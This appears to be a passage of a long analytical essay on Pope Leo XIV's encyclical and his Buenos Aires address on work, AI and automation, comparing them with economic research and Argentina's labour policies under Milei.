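Paragraph 150 is mostly about people who keep their jobs. Leo writes that new ways of working are not necessarily better, despite the promise that automation, robotics and AI will improve work for everyone. AI "frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines", he writes, when designers should fit machines to workers. It can take away people's skills, put them under automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. The effort of keeping up can also weaken their sense of control and their willingness to try new ideas.

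A warehouse worker who used to know where everything was might now wear a headset that directs her to each shelf and times her walk. She may pack more boxes, but she no longer needs the knowledge of the stock that made her hard to replace.

Leo took most of this paragraph from *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican offices issued in January 2025. He gives no figures for how often these things happen, and the research is mixed. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems its users solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved most. Agents kept some of the improvement when the software was down, so they had apparently learned from it.

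Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found the opposite among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI for some colonoscopies, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so another change may have caused the drop. Together, the two results support Leo's claim that AI can take away skills, but they do not show that it usually does. Novices may have more to gain from it than experts.

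In the address, Leo used the paragraph for a different purpose and did not read out its list of harms in the hall. In the official Italian text, he cites it just after saying that work is not an instrument of conflict, but it supports only his remark that the structure of work can change. It contains nothing about work and social harmony. Leo discusses that in paragraph 148, where he describes people learning through their work to build together what nobody could achieve alone.

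In paragraph 151, Leo calls the fear of a rapid and significant fall in the number of jobs "legitimate" in some contexts, and says that companies often innovate solely to cut costs and raise profits. In many sectors he already sees very high pay for a few specialists and falling wages for much of the workforce. In paragraph 153 he distinguishes wealthy societies, which automate quickly and chaotically, from regions where badly paid human labour exists alongside partial technology without any real transformation. Argentina has some of both, since a software firm in Buenos Aires can automate as fast as one in Madrid, while waste pickers in La Plata still work with carts.

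AI can relieve office workers of dull tasks while creating worse work for people abroad. In paragraph 173, Leo describes the people who label data, help to train models and screen disturbing material, many of them young women on minimal wages. He also mentions children who crush rock for the minerals in electronic devices.

### Why a job is more than a wage

Leo argues that a job provides more than pay. In paragraphs 148 and 149, he says that work lets people develop their abilities, support their families, cooperate with others and contribute to society. He adds in paragraph 167 that work also helps young people form an identity, make friends and learn practical responsibility.

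In paragraph 149, Leo writes that financial help for the poor may be necessary in emergencies but cannot be the only response, because the goal is for each person to live with dignity through their own work. This counts against the idea, popular among some technologists, that governments could solve the problem of automation by sending everyone a monthly payment. It does not rule out such payments, though, and in paragraph 153 Leo calls for "progressive redistribution" and new rights of access to essential goods.

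In paragraph 154, Leo imagines a technically advanced society that employs only a small fraction of its people. Even if everyone had enough to live on, many would have no daily tasks or responsibilities, and he expects this would lead to human and cultural impoverishment. He therefore treats access to work for all as a test of any model of development. But he accepts that there may be less work in some places. He says people there will have to rethink how work is connected to citizenship, so that those without jobs can still take part in society, but he does not describe how to do this.

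The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs had published a case against this position before he wrote, in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). They ask what a planner who wanted to maximise total well-being should do if machines made human labour less and less valuable. They answer that the planner should phase work out, starting with people whose work produces little and who dislike it. People who enjoy the structure and purpose of a job could keep working for its own sake. Korinek and Juelfs accept that a planner might encourage work for a time because it gives people social ties and keeps politics stable, but they think society might eventually find better ways to provide these benefits.

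The disagreement is about whether people can get the benefits of a job without having one. A retired electrician who runs a football club has tasks, friends and responsibilities without a wage, which supports Korinek and Juelfs. But he has had a career, and his neighbours don't think less of him for having stopped. A man of 30 whom nobody has ever needed to hire is in a different position. Leo's argument is stronger for the next few decades, when most adults will still expect to work, than for a distant future in which hardly anyone does. His remark about citizenship suggests he saw this difficulty.

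### What he proposes

Leo's most specific proposal, in paragraph 156, is that companies accompany every introduction of automation or AI with "verifiable measures" that protect employment, retrain workers and involve them in the process. A supermarket chain that planned to install self-service tills could, for example, promise its cashiers other posts, pay for their training and agree the timetable with their union. An outsider could check a year later whether the company had kept its promises. Leo does not say who should check, or what should happen to a company that fails.

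He also asks companies to include the quality and dignity of work among their indicators of success. In paragraph 179 he asks them and their investors to check for forced labour and other abuses in their supply chains before harm occurs.

He gives states a longer list:

- make training and changes of job accessible to everyone, so that individuals do not bear the whole cost of adapting (156)
- supplement gross domestic product with measures that take in the dignity of work, inequality and the environment (159)
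- tax the weakest less and people with greater resources more (162)
- support business by creating conditions that favour employment, promote work where it is lacking and defend it in a crisis (168)
- encourage stable jobs and a proper balance between work and rest (169)

Pope Leo wants governments, unions, businesses and scientists to develop shared rules quickly, including international ones (paragraph 155). He supports slower adoption of AI where necessary, and in paragraph 106 he describes this as responsible care rather than opposition to progress.

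In paragraph 104, Leo says that developers should not treat their products as neutral tools, because a system contains moral choices in what it measures, ignores and optimises. A programmer who scores delivery riders on speed alone, for instance, has chosen to give no credit for caution in the rain. In paragraph 105 he asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from design to use, and in paragraph 111 he asks developers directly to be transparent and to take responsibility for the communities their work affects. He considers "alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values, insufficient if a few companies choose the values, and in paragraph 107 he calls for open discussion of those choices.

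Paragraphs 102 and 164 also clarify the sentence about the algorithm and human discernment. In paragraph 102 he lists employment decisions among the "important and sensitive" ones that people risk delegating fully to machines. In paragraph 164 he says that when algorithms influence who is hired, people must be able to understand and contest the decision, and someone must oversee it. He therefore accepts that a company may use software to help choose its staff under these conditions.

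Almost none of these proposals includes a number, a deadline or the name of an institution. This is partly deliberate, since Leo writes in paragraph 153 that no universal solution exists and that people should look for answers nationally and locally. The lack of detail makes the encyclical easier to accept in many countries, but a government could claim to follow it while doing very little.

### Progress and the people who pay for it

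Paragraph 84, from an earlier chapter, is about development in general. In paragraph 82, Leo quotes Pope Paul VI, who said that authentic development must benefit each person and the whole person. Leo then sets out the test of progress that he quoted in Buenos Aires, which rules out gains made at the expense of ecosystems, vulnerable communities or later generations. He applies this to AI in paragraph 85, asking whether such technologies really help people become more humane and fraternal.

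Many economists use a weaker test. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Suppose a port installs automatic cranes that save its customers $10 million a year and cost its poorest casual workers $6 million a year in wages. The cranes pass Kaldor and Hicks's test, because the customers could cover the workers' losses and still be $4 million a year better off. They fail Leo's test if nobody compensates the workers. Given what he writes about work in paragraph 154, he would probably not consider compensation sufficient either.

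Leo's test also has a weakness, because nearly every useful invention harms somebody. Electric light put lamplighters out of work, yet few people would deny that it was progress. Leo can reply that he objects to gains that depend on harming vulnerable people, and that a city could have adopted electric light and still looked after its lamplighters. SJES, the Jesuit secretariat, defends him along similar lines, asking whether greater productivity alone counts as progress when it harms dignity, social cohesion or nature.

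AI can shift burdens in each of the three ways he names. In paragraph 101 he says that current systems use enormous amounts of energy and water and significantly affect carbon dioxide emissions, which will harm people not yet born. The data labellers he mentions in paragraph 173 are among the vulnerable people who bear these burdens now. In the address he quoted the sentence when discussing changes in the structure of work, where, in Perfil's Spanish text, "the reason of a few" seems to prevail. The workers in the hall would have taken it to be about their jobs, although the paragraph it comes from does not mention employment.

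### Jobs or workers?

In paragraph 152, Leo welcomes technology that relieves people of hard, repetitive or dangerous tasks. But he writes that "the protection of employment opportunities" must remain the general rule, and that the pursuit of profit cannot justify decisions that systematically sacrifice jobs.

Jean Tirole, who won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics, makes the best-known argument against such a rule in *Economics for the Common Good* (2017), nine years before the encyclical. He thinks the law should protect workers rather than jobs. If dismissing people is very difficult, companies hesitate to hire, and the young and the unemployed suffer most. Workers also stay in jobs that no longer suit them because they are afraid to leave. Some historical evidence also supports his view. David Autor and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of American workers in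 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Protecting every job of 1940 would have made it harder for people to move into those new occupations.

How much of this applies to Leo depends partly on the translation. The archdiocese of La Plata published *Homilia TEDEUM 25 de mayo 2026* (2026), a homily for the thanksgiving service on Argentina's national holiday, held on the day of the launch in Rome. It quotes paragraph 152 in Spanish, which makes it the general rule to protect *puestos de trabajo*, or particular jobs. A bank clerk who loses her post but quickly finds another has lost her *puesto*, but she still has employment opportunities. Tirole's objection is therefore much stronger against the Spanish wording than the English.

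Leo's defenders deny that he wants to stop technology. Famiglia Cristiana's *Leone XIV e l’intelligenza artificiale* describes a discussion in the journal LavoroDirittiEuropa among lawyers, trade unionists, employers and economists. The article presents the encyclical as a call to govern AI so that work stays human, dignified and free. The encyclical supports the defenders' view, since a "general rule" allows exceptions and paragraph 156 is about managing change in advance.

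That answers the charge of hostility to technology but leaves open whether a company may close a department that loses money. Tirole's own solution, proposed with Olivier Blanchard, may help. A company would pay a tax when it dismisses someone, to cover the cost to the unemployment system, and courts would interfere less in return. This would meet Leo's demand that the cost of adapting should not fall on individuals alone. It would not protect the particular job, however, and Leo might want the company to try retraining first, because he thinks losing work wounds a person's dignity.

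### From August to November

Leo returned to the subject several times before he visited Argentina. In August he asked for laws that direct AI towards the common good and stop efficiency from overriding the dignity of people, including workers, according to Redes Cristianas' *León XIV reclama leyes que impidan subordinar la dignidad de los trabajadores*.

Leo asked for negotiation and shared responsibility in a message that the Spanish Catholic workers' magazine Noticias Obreras reported on 12 September. He wanted progress to preserve the dignity of work, protect the weakest and leave no "new ruins". *León XIV reclama una responsabilidad compartida* (Canales, 2026) links the message to the Pontifical Commission for Latin America and to *Fratelli tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity and social friendship. The "ruins" probably allude to *Magnifica humanitas*, where Leo recalls in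 paragraph 8 how Nehemiah, a biblical governor, rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. Nehemiah did not impose a plan from above, so he is a useful model for the negotiation Leo wants between employers and unions.

A few days later Leo backed six initiatives on the effects of AI, part of an international agenda that others had drawn up. Perfil says the agenda covers automation's effects on employment, care work, young people and *territorios*, which in Latin America often means local communities as well as their land. Such an agenda would consider the town that loses its call centre as well as the call-centre worker. Leo had already written about jobs, young people and local solutions in the encyclical. He mentioned unpaid care in Buenos Aires but not in the encyclical's paragraphs on work.

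### What he repeated in Buenos Aires

The table compares the encyclical with the address as El Pregonero and the other detailed reports describe it.

| Subject | *Magnifica humanitas* | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Employment policy | Promote work where it is lacking and defend it in a crisis (168) | Stable policies for full employment and social inclusion |
| Business success | Include the quality and dignity of work among the indicators (156) | Profit must not be the only measure |
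| Unions | Be open to new types of employment (155) | Reach workers in insecure and informal jobs |
| Power of large companies | Subsidiarity applies to technology companies (71) | Subsidiarity applies to large corporations |
| Automated decisions about staff | People must be able to understand and contest them (164) | Algorithms cannot replace human discernment |
| Property | Algorithms, platforms and data are among the goods meant for all (67) | Owners have social duties; no report of algorithms or data |
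| Introducing AI at work | Verifiable measures on jobs, retraining and participation (156) | Not reported |
| Taxes | Ask more of people with greater resources (162) | Not reported |
| Data labellers and miners | Make supply chains transparent (179) | Not reported |

Leo kept the encyclical's broad aims but left out most of the means of achieving them. He may have done so for lack of time, since he had many other subjects to cover. He may also have wanted to avoid taking sides in Argentine politics, where a call for higher taxes on the rich would have sounded like an attack on Milei's programme. A union negotiator looking for a contract clause will find more to use in paragraph 156 of the encyclical than in the address.

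Paragraph 96 of the encyclical lists six principles, the last of which is social justice. Leo ended his Buenos Aires address with a list of five that left out social justice, although he defended it elsewhere in the address. In Argentina the phrase is a slogan of Peronism, the movement Juan Perón founded in the 1940s, and Milei has called the idea an aberration.

The claim that a worker's presence and effort have intrinsic value is new too. The closest phrase in the encyclical's passages on work is "the irreplaceable role of the individual" in paragraph 152. Leo also added the example of Enrique Shaw, the appeal to overcome polarisation, Francis's "three Ts" and the praise for popular movements for his Argentine audience. Those movements appear only briefly in the encyclical, in paragraph 13's list of groups that should help to build a better society.

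## What he asked of governments

Leo XIV told governments what to aim for in employment policy and left them to choose the means. He made four requests, one in his passage on unemployment and three straight after his warning about AI:

- keep access to work for everyone a priority of public policy
- stop technological change from shutting people out of work and society
- pursue stable policies that favour full employment and social inclusion
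- place those policies in an ethical framework in which the economy, the market and the state help to redistribute opportunities fairly

Lejtman's headline quotes Leo as saying that access to work "must remain" (*debe seguir siendo*) a priority, which suggests that governments already accept it as one. Argentina's constitution does so in Article 75, which requires Congress to provide for job creation, the training of workers and "economic progress with social justice". According to InfoVaticana's *El Papa, ante empresarios y sindicatos en Argentina* (2026), Leo also repeated the encyclical's view that access to work is a test of any model of development. By that test, a minister who reports lower inflation and higher output would still have to say how many people can find a job.

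Reports differ on what he wanted states to prevent. NoticiasNet's *León XIV alertó sobre los riesgos de la IA en el trabajo* (2026) reports that he asked them to avoid a mass loss of jobs. El Pregonero reports that he asked them to intervene so that new technology does not bring new forms of exclusion. If a bank closes 2,000 teller posts and the government helps nearly all the tellers find other work, the government has prevented exclusion but not the loss of jobs. El Pregonero's version is probably closer to what he meant, since the encyclical accepts that people will have to change jobs and asks states to help them.

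Economists usually take full employment to mean that almost everyone who wants a job can find one fairly soon, with a small share of people between jobs. Leo gave no target rate. His word "stable" matters in Argentina, where labour law tends to change with the government. In 2000 Congress passed a reform that lengthened trial periods for new staff. It repealed the reform in 2004 after a scandal over alleged bribes to senators, and employers who had planned around the first law had to start again.

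The fourth request is to redistribute opportunities, not income. An opportunity could be a place on a training course or a loan to buy a sewing machine. Leo assigned part of this task to the market, so a bank that lends to a waste pickers' cooperative is doing some of what he asked. His wording makes the argument about taxes less heated but doesn't settle it, because training courses cost money and governments raise most of their money through taxes.

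### No laws, taxes or benefits

Leo named no law for Congress to pass or repeal, and he proposed no rule for AI, no tax and no payment to people who lose their work. Redes Cristianas reported that he had called for AI legislation in August, but no such request appears in the detailed accounts of the November address.

John Paul II was more definite in paragraph 18 of *Laborem exercens*, where he called paying unemployment benefits a moral duty because unemployed workers and their families need to live. Argentina pays such a benefit, but caps it at the minimum wage and limits it to people who lost a registered job. Leo could have asked for a higher cap without adding anything to Catholic teaching.

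He could also have mentioned Argentina's 1991 employment law, which required companies to open talks with the union, under the labour ministry's supervision, before making large job cuts for economic or technological reasons. For firms with fewer than 400 employees, the duty applied to cuts affecting more than 15% of the staff. The call centre that dismisses 30 of its 200 employees would be exempt by one person, since 30 is exactly 15%. A government wanting to act on the Pope's warning about automation could lower that threshold, or require the company to explain what its new software will do.

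He had good reasons to leave out such details. He was a guest in the country, and recommending a specific threshold, such as 10%, would have invited an argument about the number. But without them, almost any government can say it agrees with him. Milei's ministers believe their programme will produce full employment, and the Peronist ministers before them believed the same of theirs.

### How far the state should go

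Leo limited the state's role through subsidiarity, the principle that the state should leave to smaller bodies what they can do themselves but keep its power to regulate for the common good. Moreno emphasised the state's power to regulate in La Nación, reporting that the Pope valued the state's involvement.

In September 2025, Leo had sent a message to a conference of Argentine industrialists. *Leone XIV agli industriali*, an article on the Italian Catholic news site La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, took the message to mean that the common good is a task for everyone in society and not for the state alone, an emphasis that suited the audience. He also recalled the duty not to harm the livelihood of the least favoured even slightly, and called the economy an essential but partial aspect of society.

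John Paul II had made both points in paragraph 48 of *Centesimus annus*, his 1991 encyclical on the economy after the fall of communism in eastern Europe. He wrote that the state could not directly guarantee everyone a job unless it controlled all of economic life, but that it still had a duty to create the conditions for employment, stimulate business where it was lacking and support it in a crisis. Leo repeats these duties almost exactly in paragraph 168 of *Magnifica humanitas*.

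This rules out both a planned economy in which officials assign people to jobs and a government that treats unemployment as outside its responsibility. It allows most of what democratic parties propose, including a good deal of what Milei has done.

### The speech in front of Milei

Argentines were already arguing about Leo's views on the economy before he spoke at the university. El Día's *Emotivas palabras del Papa a días su visita al país* (2026) reports that he alluded to social justice at his last Vatican audience before the journey, while Milei publicly welcomed him. Milei received him at the Buenos Aires city airport on the afternoon of 8 November. Infobae's *25 fotos del primer día del papa León XIV a la Argentina* (2026) reports that the two then talked privately for 40 minutes at the Casa Rosada, the presidential palace, before an event for political leaders, officials and diplomats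 at the Palacio Libertad, a cultural centre.

There the Pope said that the economy must serve people. Two other themes of the speech, according to ecovida ambiente's *León XIV en Argentina* (2026), were that democracy needs dialogue and that young people need opportunities. La Nación's *León XIV, en la Argentina* (2026), published in a Paraguayan newspaper, quotes him as saying during the visit that he was thinking especially of families living with uncertainty, people looking for work, and workers who struggle to cover their household's needs. He also included old people who had spent years helping to build society. Milei had vetoed pension increases in 2024 and 2025, and pensioners had been protesting outside Congress every week.

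The dispute was about whether Leo had criticised President Milei. Diario Junio wrote that the principles in the university address contrast with much of the government's economic direction. The Catholic site InfoVaticana wrote that the address continued his speech to the authorities, in more technical language about companies, property and employment. It did not describe either speech as an attack on Milei.

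Leo named no government in his sentence about the economy, but he chose to say it in front of Milei and repeated it the next day. Before taking office, Milei had called Pope Francis the representative of the evil one on earth, though the two embraced at the Vatican in February 2024. Given that history, Leo must have expected people to apply his words to Milei, but he did not pass judgment on any particular policy.

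Milei can accept the sentence on his own terms. He would say that companies in a free market earn money only by giving people what they want, so the economy serves people without anyone ordering it to. His critics reply that a market responds to people with money to spend and does little for a family that needs a bigger flat but cannot pay the rent.

### The case for deregulation

Milei set out the theory behind his programme at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He argued that free-enterprise capitalism is the only way to end hunger and poverty, and that entrepreneurs who succeed by serving customers are benefactors of society. In his view, markets fail only when someone uses coercion, and the state is the main source of it. He called social justice unjust because governments fund it with taxes, which people do not pay voluntarily.

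The argument on employment is that a company hires when it expects a new worker to bring in more than she costs. Payroll taxes add to that cost, and so does the risk that a dismissed employee will sue for an unpredictable sum. Inflation makes the income she would bring in just as uncertain. On this view, if the government balances its budget, ends inflation and makes contracts predictable, companies will invest and compete for staff, and that competition will raise wages.

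The government has strong evidence from the years before Milei. Registered private employment had hardly grown since about 2011, although the population had, and the labour laws his ministers wanted to change were in force throughout. Defenders of those laws could not say that the laws had produced many good new jobs, but they could point to other causes of the weak job growth, such as recurring currency crises, high inflation and recession.

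INDEC, the national statistics institute, publishes the unemployment, inflation and poverty figures, and the labour secretariat counts registered employees. The table compares the end of 2023, when Milei took office, with the end of 2025.

| Measure | End of 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, fourth quarter | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Registered private employees | just under 6.4 million | about 6.2 million |
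| Inflation over the year | 211% | 31.5% |
| People in poverty, second half of the year | 41.7% | 28.2% |

Anyone who judges an economy by prices can call this a success. Lower inflation helps the poor most, because they keep what little money they have in cash. The fall in poverty also supports the government's case, although researchers at the Observatory of Argentine Social Debt, part of the Pope's host university, have argued that the official numbers exaggerate it. They accept that poverty has fallen, but point out that part of the drop comes from better measurement of incomes and an outdated basket of goods.

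The record is worse by Leo's standard of access to work. The economy grew 4.4% in 2025, but registered private employment fell. Much of the growth came from farming, mining and finance, which can expand without hiring many people, while manufacturing shed workers. More people turned to self-employment. Diario Panorama's *El papa León XIV defendió la justicia social en la UCA* (2026) reports that the Pope asked for growth to benefit all of society. Growth without registered jobs makes that harder.

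Two years may be too short a test. Ministers argue that companies protected from competition have to shrink before more productive ones can grow, and that investment takes time to create jobs. They could be right, but unless they give a date by which the new jobs should have appeared, no employment figure could count against their argument.

### The figure of 465,811 lost jobs

The Centro de Economía Política Argentina (CEPA), a think tank critical of the government, says 465,811 jobs have been lost under Milei. In the official series, registered private employment had fallen by close to 200,000 by the end of 2025, less than half CEPA's figure.

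Much of the difference probably comes from whom each series counts. CEPA's regular reports have used records from the workplace accident insurance regulator, which cover both public and private employees, about 9.9 million people when Milei took office. Milei has deliberately cut the public payroll, so a count that includes it will show larger losses. A loss of 465,811 is 4.7% of those 9.9 million. It would be more than 7% of registered private employees, and the labour secretariat's series to the end of 2025 does not show a fall that large.

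CEPA counted about 290,000 job losses in the two years to November 2025, or roughly 12,000 a month. If the larger figure continues the same series, losses sped up to 17,000 a month or more in 2026, but they may not have sped up at all if it adds another group of workers.

The figure can therefore serve as an estimate of the net fall in insured employment, but not as a count of private-sector dismissals. It leaves out people who lost one registered job and found another, and anyone who wasn't registered in the first place. Neither series records why a job disappeared, so neither can show how many losses AI caused.

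### The labour reform

The Pope did not mention Milei's labour reform, Law 27,802, although his audience included both its supporters and the people suing to stop it. Congress gave the law final approval on 27 February 2026, and it came into force in March. The CGT challenged it in court. A labour judge suspended about 80 articles at the end of March, and an appeals court restored them in April while the case continued.

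Under the law, employers count fewer parts of a worker's pay when they calculate severance. The law allows longer working days in exchange for time off later, requires more services to keep running during strikes, and lets a company-level agreement override the industry-wide one. It also reduces employers' social security contributions for some new hires for several years.

Its most unusual measure is a fund from which companies pay compensation when they dismiss people. Large employers pay in 1% of wages and smaller ones 2.5%, and the state lowers their social security contributions to offset this. The fund is nearly the reverse of Blanchard and Tirole's tax on dismissals, because money that would have gone to social security helps pay for dismissals. It protects a small business, such as a bakery, from a payout that might have closed it. Critics object that pensioners bear part of the cost.

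Research offers little support for either side's boldest predictions. Gordon Betcherman's *Labor Market Regulations* (2015) reviewed studies from developing countries and found that job-protection rules usually had modest effects on employment. The economist Hugo Hopenhayn studied a 1995 Argentine reform that introduced trial periods and temporary contracts, and found that it greatly increased turnover in the first months of a job. Easier dismissal can therefore help more people start jobs without giving them lasting work. Leo asked for both access to work and inclusion, and a young man who goes through four trial periods in two years has had access without inclusion.

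### AI investment and AI rules

Milei wants Argentina to become a centre for AI. In 2024 Demian Reidel, then head of his council of advisers, promoted the country to technology companies as a refuge from excessive regulation elsewhere. Argentina's south suits data centres because it is cool and has plenty of wind and gas.

The main incentive is RIGI, a scheme for large investments that Congress approved in 2024. A company that commits at least $200 million can receive lower taxes, easier access to foreign currency and a promise that tax, customs and currency rules will not change to its disadvantage for 30 years. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre project in Patagonia worth up to $25 billion, but the letter does not oblige them to build it. A data centre needs thousands of workers during construction and comparatively few afterwards.

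Argentina had no general AI law in early 2026. The previous government had issued non-binding recommendations for trustworthy AI in the public sector in 2023, and Congress had not passed any of the several AI bills its members had introduced. An employee who suspects that software chose her for dismissal has to rely on ordinary labour, discrimination and data protection law.

Milei's supporters can argue that a poor country should attract the AI industry before regulating it. European-style rules cost a start-up in Córdoba more, relative to its income, than they cost Google, and a country that stays out of AI may lose jobs to countries that use it. The Pope did not answer this serious argument about timing. His request for stability still invites an awkward comparison, because the state has offered 30 years of predictable rules to companies that build data centres but nothing similar to payroll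 clerks whose work those companies' customers may automate.

### Subsidiarity on both sides

Milei's supporters can find much to agree with in the Pope's use of subsidiarity. Leo praised waste pickers, small farmers and artisans who, El Pregonero reports, organise themselves rather than wait passively for help from the state. Company-level bargaining also brings decisions closer to the people they affect. A furniture factory in Misiones has different costs from one in Buenos Aires, and its owner and staff may know better than national negotiators what wage will keep it open.

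The critics can cite the same passage, because unions and cooperatives are among the smaller bodies that Leo wants the state and large companies to support. In the furniture factory, a staff committee of five may have less power against the owner than a national union would. If so, moving the decision down to the company has strengthened the owner and weakened the union that stood between him and each worker. Milei's government has also withdrawn money from smaller bodies without checking whether they could manage alone. After taking office, it halted most national public works and told provinces and private investors to take over. Richer provinces finished some of the roads, while poorer ones left them half built.

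The two sides differ most over what happens when smaller bodies fail. In Catholic teaching, the larger body then has a duty to step in. In Milei's theory, a market without coercion cannot fail, so this situation never arises. He and the Pope can therefore agree to close a ministry that does a cooperative's work badly, but disagree about whether the state has a duty to help a town whose only large employer has shut.

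Under subsidiarity, who should act on AI depends on the task. A company and its union are usually best placed to decide how to introduce a scheduling program and whom to retrain. A town that loses its call centre also loses tax revenue, so it will probably need national money for new training. Only a national government, or several acting together, can make a foreign AI supplier explain how its system ranks employees, so subsidiarity supports Milei least on AI regulation.

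## What he asked of businesses

Subsidiarity suggests that companies and their unions should settle most questions about AI between them, so a lot depends on what owners count as success. Leo XIV addressed this in his message to employers. He began by praising them as creators of jobs who, in the Spanish that Punto Biz quotes, often risk their own wealth. He added that nobody creates wealth without getting personally involved and accepting an uncertain future.

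Leo said that business is a noble task, provided it follows the principle that property and capital have a social function. El Pregonero reports him as saying that when people treat profit as the only criterion of success, the company loses its humanity and becomes "a structure of sin that generates exclusion". He also asked employers to direct investments towards dignified work and care for the environment, and to judge financial results by what they do for the common good.

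Leo did not distinguish between employers in his praise, but it fits some better than others. A woman who mortgages her house to buy a lathe can lose the house if orders stop coming in. The chief executive of a bank risks mostly other people's money, and will probably leave with a payout if things go wrong.

### Profit as one measure among several

Leo objected to treating profit as absolute (*absolutizar*), not to profit itself. John Paul II had written in *Centesimus annus* that profit is a legitimate sign that a business is working well, but that a company's accounts can be in order while it humiliates its workers.

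The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic argument for the opposite view in 1970. He wrote that an executive who spends company money on social aims is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or employees, who could have chosen their own good causes. Friedman did expect companies to obey the law and ethical custom as they pursued profit, but he would have left retraining redundant clerks to governments, or to shareholders acting as private citizens.

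Leo's requests of businesses depend on his view of ownership. He said that private property has a "social mortgage", according to El Destape's *Las diez frases mas fuertes del discurso del Papa León XIV* (2026). John Paul II had used the phrase in Puebla, Mexico, in 1979. A family with a mortgage owns its house, but the lender has a claim on its value. Under the Catholic principle of the universal destination of goods, everyone has a similar claim on what people own. InfoVaticana quotes Leo as saying that people are not absolute owners, but custodians of a legacy they must share justly.

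On this view, shareholders do not own the profit unconditionally, so a manager can spend part of it on retraining without taking what is rightfully theirs. They still own the company and can sell it, earn a return and choose who runs it. *Centesimus annus* also says that owning factories and equipment is legitimate when it serves useful work, and loses its justification when owners profit by preventing others from working. A baker who buys a faster oven and hires a driver to deliver the extra bread easily meets this test, while a company that buys a rival's plant only to shut it fails it.

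The comparison with a mortgage has a weakness. A bank tells the family how much it owes, but no one can tell an employer when she has paid off her debt to society. The law could set an amount. Article 14 bis of Argentina's constitution has included a right for workers to share in company profits since 1957, but Congress has never passed a general law to put it into effect.

Leo also warned employers about greed, which he called "a disease of the heart", quoting Francis. Francis had said in January 2024 that greed is not a disease of the wallet, so people can be greedy whether or not they are rich.

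### How a company becomes a "structure of sin"

The phrase "structure of sin" is puzzling because, in Catholic teaching, only a person can sin. Its history is largely Latin American. The region's bishops described widespread injustice as a "situation of sin" at their 1968 conference in Medellín, Colombia, and John Paul II developed the idea in *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987), an encyclical on development. He explained that such structures begin with the acts of particular people, then grow stronger, spread and lead others to do wrong. He wrote that they typically arise when people pursue profit or power whatever the consequences.

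Suppose a supermarket chain pays branch managers a bonus for cutting wage costs. One manager cuts her cleaners' time by two hours a night. Head office makes her figures the target for every branch, and the other managers cut their cleaners' hours too. Ten years later, the people who designed the bonus have retired. A new manager who thinks the cleaners have too little time will miss her target if she gives them more, and her successor will probably take the hours away again.

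Software can make such a rule last longer. If the chain builds the target into its scheduling program, the program will cut the hours every week without any manager having to tell a cleaner in person. Most managers may not know the target exists.

The phrase does not excuse individuals. In *Reconciliatio et paenitentia* (1984), John Paul II blamed those who cause or exploit an evil, and those who could limit it but do nothing out of laziness, fear or indifference. In the supermarket, the directors are more to blame than the new manager, though she could still complain.

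Employers can easily applaud Leo's sentence, because hardly any company would admit that profit is its only criterion. To test whether a company applies others, one can look at decisions in which profit conflicted with the interests of its staff. If the company chose profit every time, its other criteria did not affect those decisions.

### Enrique Shaw

Leo's example of a good employer was Enrique Shaw, who helped found the university where he was speaking. According to Catholic News Agency (2025), Shaw was born in Paris to an elite Argentine family in 1921, founded the Christian Association of Business Leaders (ACDE) in 1952 and died of cancer in 1962. Pope Francis declared him venerable in 2021, a step towards sainthood that recognises a life of exceptional virtue.

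After serving as a naval officer, Shaw joined Cristalerías Rigolleau, a large glassmaker in Berazategui, south of Buenos Aires, and rose to run it. He also campaigned for family allowances (extra pay for workers with children), which Argentina extended to commerce and industry in 1957.

Shaw's admirers most often tell a story about planned dismissals, which they usually date to 1961. The glassworks employed about 3,400 people, and its American investors wanted to dismiss 1,200 of them. Shaw, who already had cancer, said he would resign if the plan went ahead, and proposed a way to keep everyone on. The investors gave in. When he needed transfusions the following year, about 260 workers came to give blood, and he told them he was happy that workers' blood now ran in his veins.

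Most of this comes from his family, his colleagues and the people promoting his sainthood, who had reason to remember him well. The story lacks business details, such as what it cost to keep 1,200 people or how many still had their jobs a few years later. It is good evidence that Shaw was prepared to lose his own post, and the blood donors are good evidence of what his workers thought of him, but the story is weaker evidence that his decision was good for the business.

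Shaw's situation also differed from that of an employer considering AI. A manager who keeps glassworkers through a bad year can hope to need them again when orders recover, but if a program takes over a clerk's work, that work will not come back, and the company has to find her something else to do. Shaw had an easier market too, because high tariffs protected Argentine manufacturers from imports. Milei has lowered those tariffs.

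### The message of November 2025

Leo had already held up Shaw as a model a year earlier, in *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (Leo XIV, 2025). He signed it on 8 September 2025 for the Argentine Industrial Conference, which received it on 13 November. He wrote that Shaw promoted fair wages, encouraged training, looked after his workers' health and helped their families with concrete needs. He also wrote that Shaw valued profitability as a way to sustain a humane and just company, but did not treat it as an absolute. Leo did not mention the 1,200 dismissals in the message.

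In Buenos Aires, Leo reused part of his 2025 message. El Pregonero attributes to Shaw the view that industry should be "a true community of people called to grow together", but in the 2025 message those words are Leo's summary of what Shaw understood. In *Centesimus annus*, John Paul II had called the business firm a community of persons.

Leo was tactful about politics. He wrote that Shaw went to prison "during times of political tension". Catholic News Agency adds that this was in May 1955, under Juan Perón, whose movement most CGT leaders support. Perón was then in open conflict with the church, and the armed forces overthrew him that September.

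An employer could apply two ideas from the message to AI and automation, though it contains nothing about either. One is that a business should count human development, social cohesion and care for creation as part of its success. The other comes from Leo XIII, who thought a fair wage should let workers save enough to buy some property. The popes who defended private ownership wanted more people to have it, and a company that gives its staff shares when it automates would be acting on that.

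### An insurer with 60 clerks

Ginés García Beltrán, a Spanish bishop, told a national meeting of Christian business leaders that an employer has to discern what kind of humanity a technology promotes, according to Fundación Pablo VI.

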